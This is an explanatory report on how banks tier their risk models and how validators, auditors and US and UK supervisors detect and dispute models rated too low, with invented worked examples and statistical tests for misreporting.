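The wording of an attestation probably matters more than the signature. An owner can sincerely attest that a model is "advisory" if the bank has never defined the word. A reviewer has something to check if the owner must state on the form what share of the model's outputs staff changed last year and which system the figure came from.

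The interpretation of one disputed word can decide a model's tier, especially at a bank that uses a decision tree, where each answer affects the result more than it would on a scorecard. Kiritz and colleagues saw mostly scorecards, but in PwC's survey, 70% of the 53 institutions that tier their models used decision trees and 26% used scorecards.

Someone outside the business usually decides a disputed tier. KPMG found that the independent model risk function assigned most tiers, though at smaller banks the validator did. In ProSight's 2026 survey, model risk management reported to an independent control group at 89% of institutions. Deloitte found that the head of model risk reported directly to the chief risk officer at 44% of banks, and to someone one level below at another 40%.

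### What UK and US supervisors expect

The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles, SS1/23, make a model's owner responsible for its tier and require validators to independently reassess the tier and the facts behind it. The owner therefore remains responsible for a wrong tier even if the second line signed it off, and validators can't simply accept the owner's account.

Under the principles, the bank's own policy determines whose view prevails when the two disagree. That policy has to set out who assesses materiality and complexity, what data they use, how often they repeat the assessment and how the bank approves the result. Validators need enough standing, and the right incentives, to escalate a model's misuse promptly. Internal audit checks that owners and the risk function both follow the policy. A named senior manager is accountable for the whole framework and would be a natural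 final point of appeal, although the principles don't require this.

These duties apply only to banks with permission to use internal capital models, as the PRA's *PS6/23* (2023) explains. Since April 2026 those banks have also had to assess their stress-testing models against SS1/23, according to *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, by Lagan, who writes for the accountancy firm Grant Thornton. Lagan expects banks to tier these models alongside their capital models instead of listing them separately.

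The Federal Reserve and the other US agencies put less weight on who reports to whom. In SR 26-2, they say that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, "rather than on organizational structure". They let a bank deem a model immaterial without saying who in the bank should make that judgement. But they also say that people who challenge models need enough independence to stay objective and enough influence to bring about change. They mention conflicting incentives between developers and validators as something to manage.

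The US position suits small banks, where, as ProSight notes, people do several jobs and may not know which line they belong to. A separate reporting line also doesn't guarantee a good review, as JPMorgan's rushed approval of its value-at-risk model showed. But structure matters most when a tier is disputed. When two competent people disagree after looking at the same facts, more rigour may not settle the matter, and the result may depend on which of them has the authority to decide.

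### An invented dispute about a pricing model

In this invented example, a bank's model suggests interest rates for loans to mid-sized companies. Over the past year it suggested rates for 4,000 loans worth $3 billion. The bank uses the three-question decision tree described earlier, with an exposure threshold of $1 billion. The model measures price and exceeds the threshold, so its tier depends on whether the bank uses it for critical decisions. At the yearly recertification, the owner answers no because the model only advises loan officers, who set the final rate. That answer puts the model in Tier 2.

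A validator checks the pricing system's log and finds that officers accepted the suggested rate for 3,880 of the 4,000 loans, or 97%. The validator proposes Tier 1.

The owner argues that the bank's lending policy gives officers full authority over the rate, and that officers may accept the model's rates because the rates are good. The owner also argues that officers seem to use their judgement where the most money is at stake, because the 120 loans on which they changed the rate were large, worth $660 million, or 22% of the total.

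The owner also cites ProSight's example of two banks that use the same vendor's credit model. At one, the model decides consumer loans automatically, and an officer reviews only borderline refusals. At the other, an officer weighs ten factors equally, one of which is the model's output. ProSight concludes that the model has a vastly different impact at the two banks. The owner says the pricing model is used in a similar way to the credit model at the second bank.

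The validator replies that officers followed the model on the remaining $2.34 billion of loans, which is still more than twice the threshold. The software also discourages changes, because an officer can accept a rate with one click but needs a written reason and a manager's approval to change it.

The validator's best evidence comes from nine days in March, when a data fault made the suggested rates 0.3 percentage points too low. Officers priced 110 loans in those nine days and accepted the suggested rate on 106, or 96%. If they had been comparing the rates with their own judgement, they should have accepted fewer. Those loans were worth $80 million, so the fault cost the bank about $240,000 a year in interest. The same error across all $3 billion would cost $9 million a year.

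The owner objects that 0.3 points is too small to notice and that officers would catch a serious error. The validator can't disprove this, but an error too small for an officer to spot can still cost the bank millions.

| Working day | Decision | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The validator reports the 97% figure | Stays in Tier 2 |
| 5 | The head of model risk sets a provisional tier | Moves to Tier 1, with closer monitoring and a second check on loans above $5 million |
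| 15 | The owner appeals on the last day allowed | Officers keep using it, and the full validation waits |
| 30 | A panel upholds Tier 1 | The full validation begins |

The bank delays the full validation until the appeal is decided, because it would take 60 days of work that the bank might not need. It starts the extra monitoring at once, because this takes little work and protects the bank if the validator is right.

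The panel consists of the deputy chief risk officer, the head of operational risk and a senior finance manager. None of them has a lending target or manages the validators. The owner tells them that a Tier 1 validation would delay a planned upgrade by four months. The panel asks the validators to start promptly, but it doesn't count the delay as a reason for Tier 2, because the delay doesn't affect how risky the model is.

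In half a page, the panel records the disputed question, its answer and the evidence from March that settled it. The panel also explains why it gave little weight to the lending policy, which describes what officers may do, not what they actually do, and to the 97% figure alone, which a very good model could also produce. The next owner who calls a model advisory will know what evidence to bring. Many banks could use such precedents, since only 52% of KPMG's respondents applied their tiering method consistently across the bank, while 27% did not and the rest had no tiers.

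The panel will reopen the case if the bank changes the software so that officers enter their own rate before seeing the model's, and officers then catch at least 40 of 50 wrong rates that validators plant in test cases. Officers could lower their acceptance rate just by changing the model's rates by a hundredth of a point, so acceptance would be a simpler trigger but a less reliable one. The panel will review the tier after a year even if nothing changes.

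The panel doesn't rule on whether the owner meant to mislead anyone, because the tier would be the same either way. The owner relied on a written policy and may never have seen the log. Keeping blame out of the decision also makes it easier for an owner to concede. An owner who repeats the "advisory" answer next year without mentioning the log will have a weaker excuse.

At a UK bank under SS1/23, the officers would share responsibility for the mismatch between the model's intended purpose and how they use it. If that purpose is to give advice, either the officers have to start considering its advice or the bank has to rewrite the purpose.

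### What each rule costs

The bank in this case used a higher tier only until the appeal ended. It could instead keep the higher tier whenever doubt remains, much as EU law requires for changes to capital models. Owners would then have a reason to produce evidence, because they would no longer benefit from gaps in it.

The drawback is over-tiering. Using the invented figures from earlier, each model wrongly placed in Tier 1 instead of Tier 2 wastes 21 days of validation a year, so 20 such models would occupy about two validators full time. A bank that can't hire two more people will spend less time validating the models that do belong in Tier 1.

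How much doubt should justify the higher tier depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that leaving a true Tier 1 model in Tier 2 costs the bank nine times as much as checking a true Tier 2 model too thoroughly. The higher tier is then the better choice if there is more than a 10% chance that it is correct. If a long queue makes wasted validation time more expensive and the ratio falls to three, the chance has to exceed 25%. A policy of simply choosing the higher tier when in doubt doesn't account for this difference.

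An override that can only raise tiers protects the head of model risk from pressure before a launch, because nobody gains by lobbying the head for a lower tier. But in the earlier example of a bank with ten models tiered too high and ten too low, the head could correct only the ten that were too low. The owner of a model tiered too high would gain nothing by complaining honestly and might be tempted to change an answer on the questionnaire instead. The bank can reduce this temptation by letting an appeal panel lower a tier if it gives a written reason, while the head can still only raise one. Appeals take up senior managers' time, so this works best if few cases reach the panel.

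Without a time limit, the owner can gain by stalling if the model stays in the lower tier during the appeal, and the second line can gain by stalling if it moves to the higher tier. The limit should therefore bind both sides. If it expires, the case should go to a more senior person, because an automatic win for either side would reward that side for stalling. A short limit puts the validator at a disadvantage, because the owner already has the facts while the validator may need weeks to get a log from another department. In the invented case, a validator with only five days might have found the 97% figure but not the fault in March, and the owner's explanation that the model was simply good would then have been much harder to answer.

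Someone without revenue targets doesn't gain from an early launch, but may still have an interest in which tier a model gets. Deloitte found that the validation team at smaller banks usually runs model risk management too, so the people who choose the tier often have to do the validation work it requires. Charging the business for that work would ease the pressure on the team but give model owners another reason to fight a high tier. At 63% of the banks KPMG surveyed, business units did not pay for the model risk function.

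Internal auditors have neither a sales target nor a validation queue, but if they decided appeals, they would later have to audit their own decisions. A small bank may do better to let a senior finance manager decide, provided the finance department doesn't own the disputed model. The manager will probably know less than the model's owner about how officers price loans, so the owner should be able to present evidence and question the validator's evidence, but not vote.

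## How can the second line find models rated too low?

In the invented dispute over a pricing model, a validator found the decisive evidence in a system log. A bank with several hundred models can't examine each one that closely, so the second line needs easier checks to decide which ones to investigate. The easiest checks compare what model owners wrote with records the bank already keeps. Looking for suspicious patterns across the whole inventory takes more skill, and rating models again from scratch takes the most time.

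### Comparing the inventory with the policy and the ledger

The second line can start by comparing the bank's tiering policy with its model inventory. If the policy sets a minimum rating for a type of model, a simple query can list every model of that type rated below it. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) made this comparison in 2025 and found that policies and inventories did not always match. Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), give the example of a firm whose policy rates every AI model at least "medium" for complexity but whose inventory rates such models "low".

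This is the closest thing to a published test for under-tiering at banks, but it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. A lower complexity rating doesn't always change a model's tier. The slides, which the PRA presented to 21 firms in October 2025, also don't give the number of firms with mismatches or the reasons for them (PRA, 2025).

Comparing declared exposure with the bank's ledger takes more work. The second line lists the portfolios each model covers, adds up their balances and compares the total with the owner's figure. Small differences are normal because the form and the ledger have different dates. A case is urgent when the difference moves the model across a tier cut-off. In this invented example, the cut-off for Tier 1 is $1 billion.

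| Model | Exposure on the form | Balance in the ledger | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | $0.6 billion | $1.3 billion | Check the form's date and raise the tier |
| Car loans | $0.9 billion | $1.1 billion | Ask which loans the owner left out |
| Farm loans | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion | Correct the figure and keep the tier |
| Mortgages | $5.2 billion | $5.0 billion | None |

An owner who supplies the list of portfolios will pass the check even if the list omits one. The second line can guard against this by starting from the ledger instead. Suppose the ledger holds $40 billion of loans, and the loss models in the inventory cover $34 billion. For the other $6 billion, either an owner has understated a model's exposure, the inventory lacks a model, or the bank estimates those losses without one.

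### Comparing declared uses with actual ones

An access log lists the accounts that opened a model or its output. If the owner of the small-business model wrote "marketing" on the form and the log contains four accounts from the finance department, the second line should ask what those four people do with the predictions. They may only have been checking a figure. A regular data feed to the finance department is stronger evidence that the department uses the model, because somebody had to build the feed for a purpose. If the committee that approves the loss reserve receives papers quoting the model's predictions, the evidence that the model influences the reserve is almost conclusive.

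All of these records have gaps. An analyst who gets the predictions by email won't appear in the access log, and a committee paper may give a figure without naming the model behind it. Committee papers take the longest to check, so the second line might read them only for models whose logs or feeds suggest an undeclared use, and for those with so much exposure that one undeclared use would put them in Tier 1.

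### Edits made before the owner submits the form

A bank can keep every draft of a tiering form, not just the final one. The loan-officer study by Berg and colleagues relied on this kind of record. It found that 20% of all scoring attempts fell below the cut-off, compared with 13% of final versions.

The second line can look for edits to the form that lowered the tier. An owner who changed the answer on regulatory use from yes to no three minutes before submitting may have been correcting a mistake. To find out, the second line can check the new answer against the data feeds.

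Early drafts are also useful for statistical analysis. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019), a guide to studies that compare people just above and just below a cut-off, discusses a scholarship that depends on an exam grade. If some parents successfully appeal their children's grades, the students on either side of the cut-off may no longer be comparable, but a study based on the original grades would still be valid. The guide advises researchers to find out whether people can appeal, how often they succeed and who they are. A bank could ask the same questions about edits to its forms. If one department makes most of the edits that lower a tier, the second line has reason to check that department's forms more closely.

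The log will not show that an owner tried out different answers in a spreadsheet copy of the scorecard and entered only the final set. Telling staff about the log will deter some of them from testing answers, but it will also teach others to do so in a spreadsheet. Kiritz and colleagues report that some firms keep the facts behind their tiers in spreadsheets or in the tiering tool itself, so some banks may have no log.

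### Models whose tier fell or whose use grew

The second line should also review every model that moved to a lower tier during the year. These downgrades are usually few enough to review individually, and each should have a dated reason, such as the sale of a portfolio. A downgrade just before a validation was due needs a better explanation than one just after, because it saves the owner more work.

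Growth in a model's use is harder to see because it leaves the tier unchanged. A bank can record how often each model runs and how many decisions it feeds, and compare these counts with those from the last tiering. A model that has gone from handling 200 applications a month to 9,000 (invented figures) should get a new questionnaire. Owners are generally supposed to recertify their answers when a model's uses change, so the bank can also use the counts to check whether they do.

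### Crowding just below a cut-off

If many owners of models just above a cut-off slightly understate the exposure, the inventory will contain too many models just below the cut-off and too few just above it. Economists call this bunching and developed ways to measure it largely from tax records, in which people report incomes just below the level where a higher rate begins.

In *Discretion at the Margin*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) applied the method to public purchasing in Colombia, where officials can use a quick procedure with light requirements for purchases below a value threshold. They estimated how many purchases would lie just below the threshold if values were spread smoothly. The actual number was 49,631 higher, and this excess made up 86% of all purchases within 5% below the threshold.

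Evidence from Colombia suggests that the spike came from the threshold itself rather than from officials' preference for round budgets. The thresholds change every January with the minimum wage, and the spike moved with them, leaving none at the previous year's threshold. Consulting contracts, which go to the same kind of contest whatever their value, had no spike.

A bank could run the same test when it changes a cut-off. Suppose it raises the Tier 1 cut-off from $1 billion to $1.1 billion. If models cluster just below $1 billion because owners are avoiding Tier 1, the cluster should move to just below $1.1 billion, at least on newly completed forms, whereas a cluster caused by rounding should stay near $1 billion.

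Even a spike that moves with the threshold doesn't prove misreporting. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) describes a Chinese health insurance scheme in which patients' spending bunched at the reimbursement ceiling. When the ceiling rose from 600 to 800 yuan, the spike moved with it. Patients could have produced it honestly by putting off treatment once the insurer stopped paying.

### How unlikely is 34 against 8?

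Another way to look for crowding comes from studies like the scholarship example. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) describes a test, proposed by McCrary in 2008, that estimates how densely cases lie just below and just above the cut-off and checks whether the two densities differ. The binomial test is a simpler alternative that counts the cases on each side and gives an exact probability. It suits banks better because it works with small numbers.

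Suppose a bank finds 34 models with declared exposures between $0.9 billion and $1 billion, and only 8 between $1 billion and $1.1 billion. (These figures are invented.) If each of the 42 models were equally likely to be on either side of $1 billion, the probability of at least 34 being below it would equal the probability of at least 34 heads in 42 tosses of a fair coin. About 151 million of the 4.4 trillion possible sequences of tosses contain at least 34 heads, so the probability is about 0.000034, or 1 in 29,000.

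Banks tend to have more small models than large ones, so assuming equal chances understates the probability of getting this result by chance. If a model near the cut-off had a 60% chance of being below it, the probability would rise to about 1 in 300. That is still low, but a bank that chose the range after looking at the data, or tried several ranges and reported the most striking result, should trust that figure less. The calculation also treats the 42 models as separate decisions, but a team that split a large model into ten equal parts would have made one decision and added ten models to the count.

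Chance is thus a poor explanation for the 34 models, but a legitimate cap on their use could explain them. The bank may limit models that haven't had a Tier 1 validation to $1 billion of exposure until the validators have finished. Business lines that want to lend as much as they can would then run their models just below the cap, and the exposures they declare would all be accurate.

The ledger can help separate these explanations. If it shows that 20 of the 34 models cover more than $1 billion, the owners' figures for those models are wrong. If it confirms all 34 figures, the bank should look for a written cap that the lending system enforces, and for signs that someone split a larger model.

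The second line can also check whether models' exposures grow past a cut-off after tiering. In Colombia, an official can enlarge a contract by up to half after awarding it. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also studied a higher threshold, above which officials normally have to hold an open tender, and estimated that 46.2% of the purchases bunched below it ended up above it. If a bank's models often pass $1 billion soon after tiering, its cap doesn't work or it has no cap. To allow for ordinary growth, the bank should check how fast exposures grew for models that were far from any cut-off.

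Scorecard totals need more care than exposures, because a scorecard can produce only certain totals. Some will be common because many combinations of answers lead to them. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) describes Frandsen's 2017 adaptation of McCrary's test to scores that move in steps. Before using any such test, a bank should work out which totals near the cut-off are possible.

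Few banks have enough models for a bunching test. Even a large bank with a few hundred models would rarely have 42 of them within 10% of one cut-off. If a bank has four models just below the cut-off and none just above, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 16, which is weak evidence of under-tiering. Bunching tests also miss the largest understatements. If an owner describes a Tier 1 model as a mailing tool, the model may score far below any cut-off, where the test would not detect it.

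### Re-rating a random sample

The most direct way to find out how many models are in the wrong tier is to choose models at random and rate them again. The reviewers shouldn't see the current tier, and they should collect the facts from logs, ledgers and users. If they reuse the owner's questionnaire answers, they test only whether the tool added up the points correctly. After the reviewers rate the model, the owner should have a chance to correct any factual mistakes they made.

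In an invented example, a bank has 600 models below Tier 1, re-rates 60 of them and finds that 3 belong in a higher tier. The best estimate is that 5% of the 600, or 30 models, are rated too low. The 95% interval runs from about 1% to 14%, or roughly 6 to 84 models. Only about one sample in 40 would contain three or more such models if the true rate were 1%, and only about one in 40 would contain three or fewer if it were 14%.

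That range covers both a minor problem and a serious one. Re-rating 240 models and finding 12 rated too low would give the same estimate with an interval of about 3% to 9%, so four times the work roughly halves the uncertainty. If each re-rating takes a day, the sample of 60 takes as long as one full validation in the earlier invented example.

If the second line found no models rated too low among the 60, there could still be some among the other 540. If 30 of the 600 models were rated too low, a sample of 60 would miss them all only about 4% of the time, so a bank that found none could be fairly confident that the true number was below 30. If there were only six, the sample would miss them all more than half the time, and one of the six could be the model that sets the loss reserve.

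Reviewers should also count the models rated too high. Two careful people can disagree about a model's complexity, so some apparent errors may only be disagreements. These should go in both directions. If far more ratings are too low than too high, that suggests owners slant their answers to get a lower tier or dispute only the high ratings. To make this comparison, the bank has to sample Tier 1 as well and leave out the bottom tier, where no rating can be too high.

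### Random and targeted samples

A bank that wants to correct as many tiers as possible should re-rate the models that the quicker checks flagged. Suppose it re-rates 60 of them, and finds and corrects 12 that are rated too low. That is four times as many as it corrected with the random sample, but it can't conclude that 20% of all its models are rated too low, because it chose these 60 for their warning signs.

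It can get some of both benefits by sampling at random within each group.

| Group (invented figures) | Models | Re-rated | Found too low | Estimated total too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a warning sign | 100 | 30 | 6 | 20 |
| Without a warning sign | 500 | 30 | 1 | 17 |
| All | 600 | 60 | 7 | 37 |

The bank has to scale up the findings from each group separately. If it applied the overall rate of 7 in 60 to all 600 models, it would estimate that 70 are rated too low instead of 37. The estimate of 17 in the second group is unreliable because it depends on a single finding. But a bank still shouldn't drop the random part of the sample, because almost half the models rated too low may be ones that raised no suspicion.

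Random checks also affect owners who know how to avoid warning signs. If a bank re-rates a random tenth of its lower-tier models each year, a given model has a 41% chance of being selected at least once in five years. In the earlier invented example, the owner with $5.4 million to lose breaks even at a 10% chance of being caught, and the owner with $400,000 to lose breaks even at 60%. If reviewers recognise every low tier they examine, the yearly sample would therefore deter only the first owner.

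### What internal audit adds

The second line has its own reasons to accept low tiers, especially if it has a backlog, so someone else needs to check its work. Internal auditors can repeat a few of the re-ratings, confirm that the sample was random, and look at what happened to models that the second line had flagged. They can also ask why the head of model risk raised the tier of one model but not that of a similar one.

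Supervisors differ in how much of this review they expect. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects an informed party to review the whole tiering approach periodically, including the information behind it. It also expects auditors to verify that controls and validations are adequate for the risk of the bank's models. The Federal Reserve describes the role of auditors only for banks where they are part of model risk management.

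The OCC's 2021 handbook, which it withdrew in April 2026, was more specific. It said auditors should assess whether the inventory was accurate and complete, check records of model use, and evaluate how the bank set and monitored limits on use. A bank that still did the last of these would know whether a cap could explain its 34 models. Kiritz and colleagues observed in 2019 that supervisors seemed increasingly to expect auditors to judge whether the tiering process was reasonable.

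Banks rarely publish internal audits, but a published audit of a regulator shows what such work can find. The FHFA Office of Inspector General's *The Division of Federal Home Loan Bank Regulation Needs to Improve Controls* (2025) examined models that a US housing finance regulator uses to supervise a group of lenders. The regulator tells those lenders to update their model inventories at least quarterly and to rank each model by risk, but its own modelling office had not updated its inventory since 2018, and the inventory contained no risk ratings.

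The auditors also tested samples of routine work. All seven changes to the office's models had followed its procedures, but 6 of 18 market risk reports lacked some record of the required review. Officials mainly blamed a shortage of resources and disruptions in the market data, and management accepted the recommendations. The case involves neglect rather than understated ratings. The inventory contained no ratings, so the auditors could not have tested whether any were too low.

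### What the checks miss

The checks described so far will miss some models rated too low. Reviewers can't determine from a ledger or log whether a method is "standard". Three regional copies of one model can each have a correct exposure below the cut-off, even when their combined exposure is above it. The PRA warns in its slides that identical AI techniques in several portfolios can add up to more risk than each rating suggests. Reviewers who re-rate models one at a time won't find this problem unless they also look for shared code. If the bank's rules are too lenient, a reviewer who applies them correctly will confirm tiers that are too low for the risk.

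The largest gap is models that aren't in the inventory. A random sample can't include them, and they have no form to compare with the ledger. Kiritz and colleagues think omitted models are probably less important and would mostly belong in the lower tiers. That is plausible for models people forgot to register, but not for those an owner left out to escape Tier 1.

AI may be widening this gap. The consulting firm Oliver Wyman (2025) held a discussion with heads of model risk from 10 UK banks and building societies, and reported that early experiments with AI had exposed weaknesses in how firms manage their model inventories.

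To find models missing from the inventory, the second line has to search other sources. It can look for loans that no model covers, data feeds with no registered recipient, payments to software vendors, and figures in committee papers that nobody can trace to a source. Many of the tools it finds will not be models, so this search can take more work than re-rating a sample.

Two separate searches also allow a rough estimate of how many models remain hidden. Suppose a search of data feeds finds 20 unregistered models, a search of vendor payments finds 15, and 6 appear in both. The feed search found 6 of the 15 models in the payment search, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all unregistered models, there are about 50 in total. The two searches together found 29, so about 21 remain hidden. The true number is probably higher, because models that are easy to find one way are often easy to find the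 other way too, and a spreadsheet built and used by one analyst may appear in neither search.

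## What can bank examiners see and correct?

A bank's second line will look for models rated too low only if the bank wants to find them. Examiners, who inspect banks for a supervisor, can demand the same records regardless of what the bank wants, and they see the records of several banks. They can't always make a bank correct a tier they think is wrong, and in the United States they lost much of their power to do so during 2026.

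### The examiner's evidence

Examiners rely mostly on documents the bank wrote about itself. The tiering policy sets out the bank's rules, so the examiner can test a model's tier against those instead of against personal opinion. The model inventory shows which models the bank knows about and how it rates them. A validation report shows what the validators checked and for which use of the model. Internal audit reports show whether anyone has checked the model owners' answers.

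The quality of these documents varies. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other US agencies describe a comprehensive inventory as common industry practice rather than a requirement, and accept that its level of detail will differ between banks. A US examiner may therefore get an inventory that doesn't list each model's actual uses.

Examiners can compare banks more easily than a bank's own staff can. In a horizontal review, they look at the same subject at several similar banks. If four of five regional banks put the model behind their loss reserve in the top tier and the fifth doesn't, the fifth should be able to explain why. The difference may be justified, since tiers are relative to the bank and the fifth may do much less of the lending that the model covers. The comparison also won't reveal a mistake that all five banks make.

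### Testing one tier

Suppose an examiner visits a bank with $90 billion in assets, $9 billion of capital and 400 models, and has time to look closely at ten of them. (All the figures in this case are invented.) The examiner picks ten whose tiers look low for the lending they cover, because a random sample would include many models with little at stake. One is a commercial property loan model that the inventory lists as a Tier 3 tool for "portfolio monitoring".

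The examiner first scores the model under the bank's policy, using only the owner's answers. The result is Tier 3, so the bank used its scorecard correctly and any mistake must be in the answers. The examiner then asks the finance department, not the owner, for the working papers behind the loss reserve. The papers show that the bank has used the model's default estimates for two years to set the reserve on $6 billion of loans. Adding that use raises the model's score enough for Tier 1.

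The last validation report is four pages long and three years old. The validator tested whether the model ranks risky loans above safe ones, but not whether it predicts the right number of defaults. The predicted number of defaults matters little for monitoring but determines the size of a reserve. Internal auditors reviewed the tiering process a year ago but checked only that every model had a completed form. Three similar banks put their equivalent models in the top tier.

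The examiner now knows that the tier is wrong under the bank's own rules and why nobody noticed, but not whether the model's owner knew about the reserve. Many banks would correct the tier as soon as they saw the working papers. The case is harder if the bank refuses, perhaps arguing that the finance department adjusts the estimates so heavily that the model hardly matters.

Until the OCC rescinded it in April 2026, the agency's examiners could point a bank to the 2021 handbook on model risk, which guided their reviews of how banks manage models. The handbook also covered tools that a bank had decided were not models. According to a passage quoted by the website State of AI, the controls on an AI system should match the risk of the function it supports, even if the system doesn't meet the definition of a model. Examiners can still follow the handbook's steps, but they can no longer cite it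 when a bank asks why those steps are necessary.

### Guidance that examiners can't enforce

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say that SR 26-2 sets no "enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements" and that they won't criticise a bank for not complying with it. An examiner who objects to a bank's tiering therefore has to show that it led to a breach of the law or to an unsafe or unsound practice, not just that it departs from SR 26-2.

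The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also apply to a smaller bank that uses many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking.

The OCC had already relaxed its approach to smaller banks in an October 2025 bulletin, when it told banks with up to $30 billion in assets that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year. It also promised not to give a bank negative feedback solely for how often or how thoroughly it validated its models, if the bank had "reasonably determined" this from its risks. That condition leaves examiners some room to challenge a low tier, because a bank that relied on false information about a model would struggle to defend its decision as reasonable.

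The OCC's reason was that small banks had read the 2011 guidance as strict rules. Some validated every model in full each year or set up their own modelling teams, whether or not their risks justified it. The agencies cited 15 years of supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling as reasons for the 2026 guidance. The OCC also presented that guidance as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on risk.

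*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed the change as making room for responsible innovation. The article's author agrees that the 2011 guidance suited language models badly, but objects that the agencies withdrew it for those models without replacing it. The article also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that the 2011 guidance was legally a rule, even though it was called guidance. The author expects examiners to keep asking much the same questions under the new guidance. They probably will, but since November they have had less power to insist that banks fix the problems they find.

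### A higher bar for findings

On August 27, 2026, the OCC and FDIC limited what their examiners can require banks to fix. Their rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), defines an unsafe or unsound practice and sets a standard for "matters requiring attention" (MRAs), which are problems that a bank must report to its board and correct. The rule took effect on November 2, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

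| Type of finding | What the examiner must show | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or unsound practice | Imprudent conduct that has caused material financial harm or is likely to | Obey any order that follows |
| MRA | Imprudent conduct that has caused such harm or could reasonably be expected to, or an actual breach of banking law | Inform the board and correct the problem |
| Supervisory observation | Facts that reveal a weakness | Nothing |

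Conduct is imprudent if it goes against generally accepted standards of prudent operation. A material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund counts the same as material harm to the bank.

In the invented case, the bank holds a reserve of $90 million, or 1.5% of its $6 billion of loans. If the model predicts only two-thirds of the true losses, the reserve should be $135 million. The $45 million shortfall is 0.5% of the bank's capital. The agencies declined to set a percentage at which harm becomes material, so the examiner has to judge whether this shortfall is material.

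The bigger obstacle is that nobody knows whether the model is wrong by a third, or wrong at all. A Tier 1 validation would probably show this, but the bank never did one because the model was in a low tier. The OCC and FDIC say that speculative concerns about future harm should not support an MRA. An examiner who can prove that the tier is wrong, but not that the model is wrong, may therefore be able to make only an observation.

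The bank can ignore an observation. Examiners can't ask for a plan to deal with it or track whether the bank makes changes. They also can't turn it into a matter requiring attention (MRA) just because the bank has ignored it through several examinations. If the bank's circumstances change, for instance because property prices fall, the same facts might later justify an MRA. By then, the bank may already be taking losses that its reserve is too small to cover.

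Comparisons with other banks also carry less weight. The agencies agreed with commenters that prudent operation doesn't require a bank to adopt the best practices that examiners see at its peers. The top-tier ratings at the three similar banks are still a good reason to look at the property model, but they don't by themselves show that the bank was imprudent.

### What an examiner can still use

The rule lets examiners consider several practices together. One under-tiered model may not threaten a bank's finances, but 30 of them, covering most of its lending, might. The examiner would first have to find them, which takes more time than testing ten models.

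A breach of law is easier to use, because the examiner doesn't have to show material harm. One example from the agencies is an inaccurate quarterly financial report, which can support an MRA if the effect is "more than minimal", a lower standard than "material". If the property model has already made the reported reserve wrong, the examiner may be able to cite the report instead of the tier. Breaches of laws on money laundering and equal access to credit also count. But the breach must have already happened, so the examiner can't use this approach for a model that might go wrong next year.

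The agencies also treat a lower level of harm as material at larger, riskier or more complex banks, where they may look at the effect on a single business line. The OCC may take enforcement action against a large bank for practices that would not lead to a similar response at a community bank, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*.

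Examiners can also use the facts behind an observation to support the overall rating they give a bank. This may become harder, because in May 2026 the council that coordinates US bank examinations proposed tying those ratings more closely to a bank's financial condition.

The rule doesn't change the standards for individuals. The agencies had proposed to include them, but decided against it partly because one employee can rarely do material harm to a large bank, so misconduct there might have gone unpunished under the proposal. A model owner who falsified a tiering form would in principle face the same legal standard as before, though regulators would seldom pursue so small a matter, and probably seldom did before the rule.

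### Relief or late warning?

The agencies received 36 comments on the proposed rule. One supporter said that a high share of examiners' findings concerned nonfinancial risks and that bank staff spent more and more time on them. According to *Regulators Raise the Bar*, by the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine, banks and trade groups had complained for several years about inconsistent findings and the growing use of MRAs. The OCC expects to issue fewer MRAs and estimates that this will save banks more than $100 million a year. That averages about $100,000 for each of the 986 institutions it supervises, though large banks will presumably save most of it. Some of the money would have gone to consultants, who can charge up to $1,200 an hour.

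Opponents argued that weak policies and procedures are an early sign of financial trouble, and that waiting until harm is likely often means waiting too long. They also worried about risks that are improbable but severe. The OCC and FDIC replied that the first claim didn't match their experience, and that the standard for an MRA is low enough to allow early action. For example, they said a sharp rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022, so examiners could have issued an MRA over Silicon Valley Bank's vulnerability to one.

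That reply is convincing for a large exposure that examiners can measure, but less so for tiers, because a tier determines how hard the bank looks for errors nobody has measured yet. A wrong tier is the kind of procedural weakness the opponents had in mind.

Still, many wrong tiers will never cost a bank anything, and an examiner who spends a week on a tiering form can't spend that week reviewing loans. The two agencies acknowledge that the rule could delay the discovery of risks and, in extreme cases, lead to a bank's failure. They consider this unlikely because examiners will concentrate on the largest financial risks.

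### Questions about AI

Examiners have become more active on the AI tools that SR 26-2 leaves out. In April, the OCC said the agencies would soon publish a request for information on model risk, with particular attention to banks' use of AI. The agencies do not appear to have published it by early December, but Tolomia (2026) reported in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that their examiners were already asking about AI governance, the risks of relying on vendors and how a bank would shut a system down in routine examinations.

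Some commentators think the missing guidance matters less than it seems. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to manage AI risks without it. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need. The playbook for state examiners that Pape described in September includes questions and a list of documents to consult. For AI, it may be the closest current substitute for the OCC's old handbook.

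In its November framework for AI, the OCC tells examiners to fit their work to the materiality of each use, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). This is sensible, since examiners can't study every use. But if they take materiality from the bank's own classification, an owner who understates it avoids attention from examiners as well as validators. Examiners could guard against this by including a few low-rated uses in every review.

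### The UK and Canada

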